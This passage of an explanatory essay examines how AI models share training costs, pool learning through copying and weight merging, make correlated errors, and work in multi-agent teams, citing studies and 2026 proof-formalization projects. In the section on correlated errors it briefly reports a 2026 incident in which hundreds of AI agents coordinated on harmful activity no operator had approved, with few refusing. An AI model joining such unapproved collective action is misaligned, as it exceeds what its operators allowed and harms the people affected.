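Even if one company trained every model, those models would not have to act as one agent. Rival airlines, for instance, can use the same model to bargain against each other. Vipra and Korinek warn that relying on one model could spread the same flaw throughout the economy. Both airlines' instances might then misread the same contract, but each would still bargain for its own airline.

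Separate owners can also share a training cost without merging. Ten hospitals could each contribute $100 million to train one model, then run their own copies for their own patients. Together they would pay a tenth of what it would cost to train ten separate models of the same quality. Combining the computing power of ten small training runs into one would lower the avoidable error by about 30 percent. The hospitals would need a contract about training but no agreement about what the copies do afterwards.

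Research is harder to share by contract than training costs are. A developer can't judge what a rival's secret method is worth without learning it, and once it has, it has less reason to pay. A merger would avoid this problem, so AI-accelerated research may give developers a stronger reason to combine than training costs do. Even after a merger, their models could still work for customers with opposing goals.

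## Copying and pooled learning

After training a model, a developer can run a second copy for the price of the hardware, and that copy immediately has all the original's skills. Cells, ants and human workers can't copy all their skills this way. A cell passes on its genes, but an experienced ant's knowledge of the best foraging routes dies with her, and a surgeon needs years to train a successor.

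In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that hardware explains why digital computers can share what they learn more easily than people can. Digital computers all run the same program in the same way, so weights that work on one machine work on another. What a brain has learned depends on the peculiarities of that brain, so other people can only imitate what the person says and does, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

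Identical digital copies can learn from one another faster. Each copy trains on different data and computes how its weights should change, and then all the copies apply the average change. Hinton estimates in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits this way. That is as much data as about 200,000 books of 300 pages stored as plain text, at about 5 million bits each, although much of what the copies exchange may carry little new information.

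MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This is true of copies that train together. But the weights of an instance working for a customer usually stay fixed, so whatever it learns is lost when the job ends unless someone saves it.

### How much copies can learn in a day

If 10,000 instances each work for one day, they gather 10,000 days of experience, or about 27 years. How much they learn depends on how much of that experience is new.

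Suppose the instances handle complaints for an online shop. Each one sees a late delivery every day, but a certain kind of fraud only once in 5,000 days. A single worker would wait almost 14 years on average to see it. Together, the 10,000 instances see it twice a day, so pooled learning could prepare all of them for it almost immediately. They also see 10,000 late deliveries a day, but they probably learn very little from the last 9,900.

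Some lessons take time no matter how many copies are running. The copies can't find out in one day whether a customer will come back next month. A person with 27 years of experience has seen the results of many early decisions.

### Four ways to pool learning

| Method | What it transfers well | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging updates during training | Skills and facts, including those nobody could put into words | Little, if the copies average often |
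| Training on pooled records | Whatever the records show | Anything nobody recorded, such as the reason for a decision |
| Merging separately trained weights | Skills that don't interfere with one another | Parts of skills that do |
| Shared memory | Facts, instructions and warnings | Skills that are hard to describe |

Averaging works one weight at a time. Suppose a particular weight is 0.50 in two copies. Training raises it by 0.03 in one copy and lowers it by 0.01 in the other. The average change is an increase of 0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. With the simplest training method, averaging after every step has the same effect as training one model on all the data, but each copy has to send a change for every weight at every step. Developers can average less often, but the copies' weights then diverge and their changes combine less well.

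Pooling records requires less, because a model can learn from records produced by people or by a completely different model. Tesla's driving software, for example, learns from the records of millions of drivers. But records can leave out useful information, as when a mechanic's log lists the part replaced but not the noise that revealed the fault.

Shared memory is the quickest way to pool learning. If one instance discovers that a supplier has moved, it can write down the new address for the others to look up without any training, though a wrong address spreads just as easily.

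### When merged skills interfere

Model merging combines the weights of several models into one model without further training, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. This differs from agents joining under one decision procedure, since a company can merge the weights of two models and then run the result as thousands of separate agents.

Developers usually start with one base model and fine-tune it, which means giving it further training for a particular job. The change in the weights is called a task vector. The simplest way to merge two specialists is to add both task vectors to the base model:

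merged weights = base weights + task vector A + task vector B

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a math specialist and 0.47 in a coding specialist. Adding both changes, +0.06 and −0.03, to the base value gives the merged model a weight of 0.53, which neither specialist had. Whether this harms either skill depends on how much that skill relies on the weight.

Specialists built on different base models are harder to merge. Two networks can store the same feature in different places, so developers must first match up their neurons.

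Even with a common base, merging often damages at least one skill. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 25 random groups of eight specialist models. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30 percent of the specialist's score. Only one group stayed within 10 percent of the original models' scores.

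Averaging harmed some skills much more than others. When Cao and colleagues averaged eight specialist models based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 percent. On a small test about the meaning of pronouns, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 19.7 percent, far worse than guessing.

Five merging methods had trouble with many of the same tasks, so the choice of tasks seems to matter more than the method. Differences in how the specialists represented text internally predicted the damage from merging better than conflicts between their weight changes, which predicted it poorly. If two specialists represent the same sentence as points a distance *d* apart, any single point is at least *d*/2 from one of them, so a merged model has to misrepresent the sentence for at least one task.

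Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested whether merging can make a model better overall. They took four open models, collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, merged random sets of 2 to 12 versions, and evaluated the merged models on 16 general tests. Simple addition was the only one of six methods that reliably beat both the base model and the individual versions, but it usually improved the average score by less than 1 percent. A merged model might also do slightly better on average and still lose a skill that one of its users needs.

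Tests can also miss the damage from merging if they use the wrong kind of prompt. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) predicted a merged model's output by adding up the separate effects of two specialists, then measured interference as the gap between the actual output and that prediction. On prompts about code, combining coding with safety training caused about six points more interference than combining coding with math. On prompts about math, there was no difference between the two.

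The gap also depended on how Zhu and colleagues formatted the prompts. It was 6.9 points on a set of public coding prompts, but fell to 0.3 when they put the same prompts into the format used in the specialists' training. Standard tests of whether the model's code ran correctly didn't reliably detect the gap either. A developer that tests a merged model only in the familiar format could miss interference that its users will encounter.

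These experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) argues that much of the interference comes from how developers fine-tune the specialists, so developers who plan to merge specialists later might reduce it by fine-tuning them differently.

### Organizations made of copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that copying would favor groups whose members were willing to be deleted. An employer could save the state of an emulated worker when it was rested and focused, then start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times. The employer could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best and use it as the template for the next generation.

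Workers who cared about their own survival would resist deletion, but members of a "superorganism" would accept it for the sake of the group's aims. Competition between emulations would push wages down to the cost of running them. Even a small productivity advantage would then let superorganisms outbid other emulations for hardware. Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extended the argument to other intelligent software.

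Deletion would also keep the group's values stable, because no copy would live long enough for experience to change its loyalties. A government could staff its army and police with such copies. Two governments that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. Shulman thought such agreements could eventually unite many superorganisms in a singleton.

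Pooled learning is in tension with stable values, though. Resetting a copy prevents its values from drifting, but it also erases what the copy learned. Today's chatbots have a mild version of this problem, since each new conversation starts from the same weights. A developer can train the model on records of past conversations, but that training might change its values too.

Robin Hanson raised a related objection on Overcoming Bias. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to combine what they have learned, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at every job than the specialist for that job. The merging experiments give his objection some support. Training one model on all the copies' records might avoid the problem, but it takes more computation than adding weights together.

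Hanson also doubted that copies needed shared values to get most of these gains. A copy could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay for its hardware, much as farmers have long had to live on what their land produced. Property rights and contracts would then fill much of the role that Shulman assigned to loyalty. Hanson expected shared values to be hard to maintain in a large group, because parts that adapt to different circumstances can develop different values.

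Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) applies the idea of copying to companies. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and reabsorb what they learned. Google could also copy entire teams that worked well together. Companies can't do this now because they are made up of people, so a firm unusually good at making rockets can't make a hundred copies of itself for other industries.

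Patel doesn't think this has to end with one giant firm, because even a very well-informed planner needs a market to show whether its plans are working. This reason is similar to Rohin Shah's. Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

The essay's claim about copying is better supported than its claim about reabsorbing what the copies learn. Any developer can already duplicate a model, but nobody has shown that a central model can take in everything that thousands of specialized copies have learned. Patel expects reabsorbing to involve more than simple averaging, for instance written summaries or direct edits to the weights. A summary would lose some detail, but Patel suggests that this could be useful because writing a short message forces the sender to work out what matters.

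### The cost of sameness

Copies tend to make the same mistakes. If a hundred instances estimate the cost of a building from the same outdated price list, averaging their answers reduces the errors that differ between instances but not the error from the price list.

A formula shows how much this matters. Let there be *n* equally reliable instances. The error of each has a variance of *σ*², and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the sum of the errors has two parts: *n* variances of *σ*², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

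*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent instances has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent instances that would be as accurate as the group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a hundred instances and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 100/50.5, or about 2. Adding more instances hardly helps, because *m* can't exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is 2. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about voting, where persistent correlation leaves uncertainty that more voters can't remove. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula is exact for averages only if the errors have equal variances.

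Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, some of them from the same model family, to check labels for online shopping. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions. The last column of the table comes from the formula.

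| Study | Judges or forecasters | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. But the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, so a group can still be useful when its members' errors are correlated.

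Spiro's figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and Spiro reports that their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Using different developers' models therefore lowers the correlation, but not by much. Instances of a single model are likely to be more alike than models from the same family.

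Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

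Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. With independent random rankings, the share would have been 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, but the others had little chance of finding an employer whose model judged them differently.

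Correcting one model with another faces two obstacles. The first is that sometimes no model has the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 models failed on 17 of the problems. That was about two and a half times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

The other obstacle is that the right answer may be in the minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of questions got a right answer from at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

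Choosing models that differ more can slightly reduce errors in majority votes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models composed their answers to open-ended questions, then formed groups of five from the most varied models. The majority votes of these groups were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because the models were so similar to begin with.

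Correlated errors matter less when instances divide the work. A hundred instances can translate a hundred different chapters even if they all tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation matters more when they check each other's translations, or when one flaw affects all of them. Tieman and Markou point to the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused.

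Sameness is therefore a drawback of pooling and one reason to keep some systems separate. But separate ownership gives little protection if the owners train similar models on similar data.

### Pooling between separate owners

Rival airlines could bargain through copies of one model, so sharing weights doesn't require sharing goals. *AGIs as collectives* likewise allows for groups of copies with different goals. A reader's comment on the essay lists nine degrees of sameness, from bit-for-bit identical copies, through copies with the same weights but different memories, to models with different designs.

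Separate owners can also pool what their systems learn, much as the ten hospitals could share the cost of training a model and still run their own copies. Several banks that want to detect a new kind of fraud could license one model and let its developer train it on all their records, or set up a joint database. They could also use federated learning, in which each bank trains a copy on its own records and shares only the changes to the weights.

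These arrangements need rules because the weight changes may reveal something about a bank's customers, and because a bank could contribute worthless data while benefiting from everyone else's.

Rivals may also have reasons not to share. Patel argues that if any company can copy skilled workers, a company's advantage will come from knowledge and data that others lack. General Motors could run an AI as skilled as Tesla's engineers but still lack Tesla's driving records. Tesla would lose part of its lead by sharing them, whereas a bank that warns others about a fraud probably loses few customers. A merger of the two carmakers would remove Tesla's reason to refuse, but Tesla might also share the records for a high enough price.

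Pooled learning also requires less, technically, than merging the systems into one. Averaging updates works only for models with the same design and compatible weights, and merging model weights works best for models with a common base. This gives owners a reason to adopt the same base model, much as railway companies benefit from using the same gauge. Even models with different designs and bases can exchange records and written notes.

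## One general system or many specialized ones

Copies of one model start with the same skills, so they may gain less from a division of labor than cells and workers do. People specialize largely because they learn slowly. A surgeon who trains for ten years can't also spend those years becoming a tax lawyer. A model can learn from medical and legal texts in one training run, and its developer can then run one copy as a doctor's assistant and another as a lawyer's.

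A general system that does every job well has less need of partners with other abilities, but if specialists are much cheaper or better, there is a reason to keep many different systems and have them exchange their work.

### What a model can save by specializing

Two of Adam Smith's reasons for specializing apply only weakly to AI models. An instance with fixed weights gains little lasting skill from repeating a task. It can also switch from working on contracts to writing computer code within one conversation, whereas ants lose time when they change tasks.

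Switching between tasks still adds work when a job needs a lot of background material. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the window holds 150,000 tokens, and twenty questions alternate between a computer program and a set of contracts, each 100,000 tokens long. One instance can't hold both, so it has to read 100,000 tokens for every question, or 2 million in total. Two instances that each keep one set of material read only 200,000 between them. They can be copies of the same model. The saving shrinks if the operator can store the processed text and reload it.

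Large general models also do a lot of calculation for every token, even when the job is easy. Their skills can interfere with one another, as happened when researchers merged specialist models. Developers can respond by building specialists into one model, giving different roles to instances of one model, or training separate models.

### Specialists inside one model

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through nearly all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has layers with several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. If it chooses two, the layer combines their results:

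output = *g*₁ × *E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂ × *E*₂(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, *E*₁(*x*) and *E*₂(*x*) are what the two experts compute from it, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are shares that add up to 1. A common method makes each share proportional to *e* raised to the expert's score. With scores of 2 and 1, the first expert gets a share of 0.73 and the second 0.27.

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which each layer has eight experts and uses two of them for each token, so each token uses about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion weights. This reduces computation but not memory, because all the experts must stay loaded in case the next token needs them.

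In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer found that mixtures of experts trained up to seven times as fast as ordinary models with the same computing resources.

However, the experts are not specialists in the everyday sense. Jiang and colleagues found no obvious tendency for particular experts to handle biology or philosophy. Routing seemed to depend more on the form of the text, such as indentation in computer code. Developers usually also have to train the router to spread tokens across the experts, since otherwise a few experts may get most of them.

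The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are more like cell types in a body than trading partners. An expert can't run without the rest of the model, and developers train all the experts together toward one objective. The model therefore gets some of the benefit of specialization without separate agents.

### General and specialized models

General models have sometimes outperformed separately trained specialists even in the specialists' own field. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was trained for medicine, scored 86.5 percent on a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent without any extra medical training. They used careful prompts and combined several answers to each question, which took more computation than generating a single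 answer.

Small specialists do better on narrow, repetitive jobs. In *LoRA Land* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ten small open models on 31 tasks, producing 310 specialists that beat GPT-4 by 10 points on average. Each specialist was a shared base model plus a small set of added weights, and 25 of them could run on a single chip. Because such specialists need a common base and cost little to add, one developer can easily own them all.

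A specialized model is worth building only if its owner will use it enough to recover the cost of preparing it. Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per task, a small specialist costs 0.1 cent, and preparing the specialist costs $4,500. The specialist saves 0.9 cents per task, so it pays for itself after 500,000 tasks. If the price of the general model then halves, the break-even point rises to 1,125,000 tasks. Cheaper general models can therefore make it uneconomical to build specialists that would once have paid for themselves.

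Comparisons between models given equal amounts of computing also depend on whether the answers can be checked. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, gave small and large programming models the same amount of computing, which let the small ones make several attempts at each problem. When automatic tests could identify a working program, the small models did up to 15 percent better. Without such tests, the researchers had to choose among the small models' attempts by other means, and the chosen attempt was worse than a single attempt by the large model.

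All these comparisons used models much weaker than the best ones in late 2026, which can do a very wide range of tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics and helped engineers move large programs to new software. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The two products serve different customers, though they were not trained differently for their jobs.

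### Parallel work and specialization

A team of agents can outperform a single agent even if none of them specializes. Ten copies of a model, all doing the same kind of work, can translate ten chapters of a book at once. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) also distinguishes running more agents in parallel from giving them more varied roles.

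One way to tell these gains apart is to imagine two members of a group swapping jobs. A surgeon and an anesthetist who swapped would endanger the patient, but two copies of a model could swap chapters before starting without changing anything. If the copies swapped halfway through, each would have to read what the other had already read, so they would have become specialists to that extent.

In 2025, Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent planned the work and divided it among other agents, which searched in parallel and reported back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a team led by the model Claude Opus 4, with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searching, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on the company's own research test. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 stock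 index. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among its agents, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

Much of this gain probably came from doing more work. Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many, so a team used almost four times as many tokens as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. A better model could also replace some of the extra work, since upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the number of tokens for Sonnet 3.7 did.

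The separate context windows also helped, because the team could take in more material than any single agent. But the searchers were copies of the same model with different instructions. Early versions of the team divided the work badly. When the agents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both looked into 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that such teams were poorly suited to jobs with many dependencies between the parts, which at the time included most programming.

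### Teams with the same budget as one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They controlled for the teams' extra computation by letting a single agent work longer, so that it had the same total budget as a team. Members of independent teams didn't communicate, and a final step combined their results. Decentralized teams debated among themselves, centralized teams reported to a coordinator, and hybrid teams did both. The table shows a single agent's average success and how much better or worse, relative to that, the best and worst kinds of team did.

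| Task | Single agent's success | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average effect of using a team of agents was −0.3 percent, so combining agents brought no general gain. Teams helped greatly when the work could be split into separate parts. In financial analysis, for example, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations.

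Even there, independent teams, whose agents worked in parallel without communicating, achieved about 70 percent of the largest gain. They did 57 percent better than a single agent, while teams with a central coordinator did 81 percent better. The coordinator helped partly by catching mistakes. Across the tests, teams whose members or coordinator checked the work made 23 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made about 5 percent more.

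Teams of agents did worst at planning in a version of Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because the recipe took only an instant to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages about those two jobs.

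Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. The office tasks were a partial exception, since a single agent already succeeded 63 percent of the time and decentralized teams still did slightly better. The data come from only six tests, and the evidence that more agents help less when a single agent is already good gets weaker when the statistics account for that small number. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for today's tasks, though people may then give teams harder ones.

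Larger teams had to spend more of their effort on coordination. The number of turns a team took grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. With a fixed budget, the members of teams larger than three or four agents each had too little left for reasoning.

In one set of trials, combining different models brought little benefit. Mixed teams with a coordinator averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of one strong model. Mixed teams without a coordinator scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. However, the models differed mainly in general strength. A team that included one model trained for law and another trained for accounting might benefit more.

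### When groups get larger

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agent teams of different sizes built web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams, which suggests that coordinating the larger teams took more tokens per agent. Token counts don't show whether the larger teams built better applications.

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents and recorded more than 1.5 million interactions. All the agents in a group used the same model, instructions and tools, and larger groups received more work. The study tracked how agents divided tasks, revised or contradicted one another's claims, and merged several claims into one.

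Branching grew faster than merging as groups got larger. The longest chains of activity grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, while the largest merges grew to the power 0.42. At those rates, when a group is 64 times as large, its longest chains are about 34 times as large and its largest merges about 6 times as large. A measure of how much branching ended in a merge fell from 0.21 for short chains in small groups to 0.07 for the largest chains in groups of 512 agents.

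Groups of agents succeeded most often with a moderate amount of interaction. In the most intense cases, 68 percent of runs failed, and the failed runs had more contradiction and less merging than the successful ones. Adding a rule that made agents merge their claims whenever branching got too far ahead improved success, most of all where the imbalance had been worst. This supports the view that poor integration caused some of the failures.

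A few agents also ended up doing much of the work. In the largest groups, the most active tenth did about 34 percent of it, even though no agent had started with a special role. Venkatesh and Cui explain this with a rule in which agents tend to build on claims that have already attracted attention:

probability of choosing a claim = (its past activity)^*β* / (sum of the same quantity for all claims)

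If *β* is 1 and one of two claims has nine responses while the other has one, the first has a 90 percent chance of getting the next response. Agents whose claims get noticed early therefore stay busy. This produces unequal roles even among equally able agents, and it may waste effort on a bad idea that happened to come first.

Roles can have even more arbitrary origins. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol that spent three hours in Minecraft after being told to build a thriving civilization. An agent called Ada became the leader because her name came first in the directory. The others asked her for approval, and the group developed written rules, permits and a ration ledger. They exchanged about 5,900 messages but spent the run in crowded shelters with little food, so their elaborate division of roles did not make them productive.

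The models Venkatesh and Cui name include GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are small and old by late-2026 standards. Newer models may integrate their work better. Imas and colleagues predicted that firms could keep growing if agents coordinated well enough, and these experiments suggest that at least the older models did not coordinate that well.

### The proof projects of 2026

Much larger teams of agents have since succeeded in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but nobody had written out every step in a form that a computer could verify. Dozens of agents did this in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and used about 6 billion tokens.

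The agents all ran on one general-purpose model, and their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped the statements still to prove and the dependencies between them. A person occasionally suggested priorities. The project therefore succeeded because coordination improved, and it did not need agents trained in different branches of mathematics.

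*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two months later, a team of 1,000 agents on a newer model repeated the proof in 28.7 hours. One agent led, and the other 999 waited for its assignments. They tracked tasks and kept notes in an ordinary shared database, without the special platform or a researcher to direct them.

The second team was about nine times as fast as the first but used only a third as many tokens. It therefore produced tokens only about three times as fast, despite having at least ten times as many agents. The other threefold gain came from needing fewer tokens, perhaps because the model was better and the agents started with 47 intermediate results from the first proof. The comparison can't separate the effect of the larger team from these changes.

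A larger project followed in October. Finite groups are collections of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube onto itself, and the finite simple groups are their basic building blocks. About 100 mathematicians classified the simple groups in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification in 24 days. The project found and had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

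People had divided the original proof among specialists partly because nobody could master all of it quickly. The agents could work from 715 papers and books and an initial plan, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues make available as an interactive map in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The humans on the project still specialized somewhat. The contributor list separates mathematics from engineering, though several people did both.

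Mathematics in Lean is an unusually good setting for large teams. Once one agent has proved a statement, another can use it without reading the proof or trusting the agent that wrote it, because Lean has checked the proof. This removes much of the integration work that Venkatesh and Cui's larger groups could not manage. A team writing a government budget has no comparable way to check that each chapter fits the others.

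Even in mathematics, some steps have to wait for others. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence and *n* agents can divide the rest perfectly, the team is faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten agents are 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand agents are 9.9 times as fast. The speedup cannot exceed a factor of ten, however many agents are added.

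Researchers at Tsinghua University measured this kind of gain while formalizing four theorems from the same classification. Their system ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the system worked 4.2 times as fast as it did without parallel work. One of the proofs involved 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependent statements had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long, even unlimited agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one agent.

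These projects are strong evidence for gains from parallel work but weaker evidence for gains from specialization, because the agents on the Fermat proofs had the same skills and could have swapped roles at the start. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that additional agents mostly solve more problems sooner and add much less to the difficulty of the problems they can solve. An introduction to the essay mentions, as a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit a large swarm of agents for that result. Settling the matter would require giving one agent the same model and the same total computation.

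### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Drexler

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated the question of one system or many on Overcoming Bias in 2008, before these models existed. Yudkowsky thought a single project might find a few deep insights into how to design a mind, and that its AI could then improve itself and outgrow the rest of the world without needing to trade with it. Hanson expected powerful AI to need a vast stock of knowledge and many separate innovations. He thought no single project could produce them all, so many specialized contributors would share or sell their work, and progress would be spread widely.

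Yudkowsky doubted that part of one AI's mind would be useful inside another AI with a different design. Hanson replied that systems built to share such parts would outcompete those that weren't.

In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple, general design could replace much accumulated human knowledge. Hanson pointed out that Go is one narrow problem, so the result was weak evidence about how many tools a general intelligence would need.

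Later systems support parts of both views. A single model can now prove theorems, write programs and design electronics, which is closer to Yudkowsky's expectation that one system could cover many fields than to Hanson's picture of many specialized tools. But the model learned from the writing of millions of people, so Hanson was right that it would need an enormous amount of knowledge from others. Several companies also have models of similar ability, and none has outgrown the rest of the world on its own. It is unclear whether that will last, because AI research has recently accelerated.

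The dispute over whether AI systems can exchange parts has also had a mixed outcome. Developers struggle to merge the weights of models built on different base models, as Yudkowsky might have expected. But models of any design can exchange text, code and checked proofs, so they can share a lot without sharing their internal workings.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a further alternative in which advanced AI is a growing collection of services that each perform a limited task. One service might translate documents, another might design a bridge, and others would develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, but no single agent with long-term goals would have to run them.

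Developers often start an AI instance for a particular job, give it limited resources and stop it when the job is done. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They have more trouble working as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy.

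The services are less distinct than Drexler's description suggests, though, since one general model can supply many of them. They can also temporarily combine into something close to a single agent. During the second Fermat proof, 1,000 instances shared one goal and followed one leader's plan, so for 28.7 hours they nearly met the definition of a merger. This did not permanently join separate agents, because every instance came from the same model and the team existed only for that job.

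## Comparative advantage between unequal AI systems

Comparative advantage can make trade worthwhile between two species even if one is better at everything. The idea comes from an argument the economist David Ricardo made about countries in 1817. Applied to AI, it suggests that weaker systems could keep a role alongside much stronger ones, which would have a reason to trade with them.

### Two models with ten hours each

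Suppose two companies each own one model and have ten hours on equally good hardware. In an hour, each model can write either mathematical proofs or document summaries.

| Model | Proofs per hour | Summaries per hour | Summaries forgone per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Weak | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The strong model is ten times as productive as the weak one at proofs but only twice as productive at summaries. It gives up 10 summaries for each proof it writes, while the weak model gives up 50, so the strong model has a comparative advantage in proofs and the weak one in summaries.

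If each model divides its time evenly, they make 55 proofs and 750 summaries in total. If the weak model writes only summaries, it writes 500. The strong model can write the other 250 in two and a half hours and spend the remaining seven and a half on proofs. Together they then make 75 proofs and 750 summaries, which is 20 more proofs from the same hardware.

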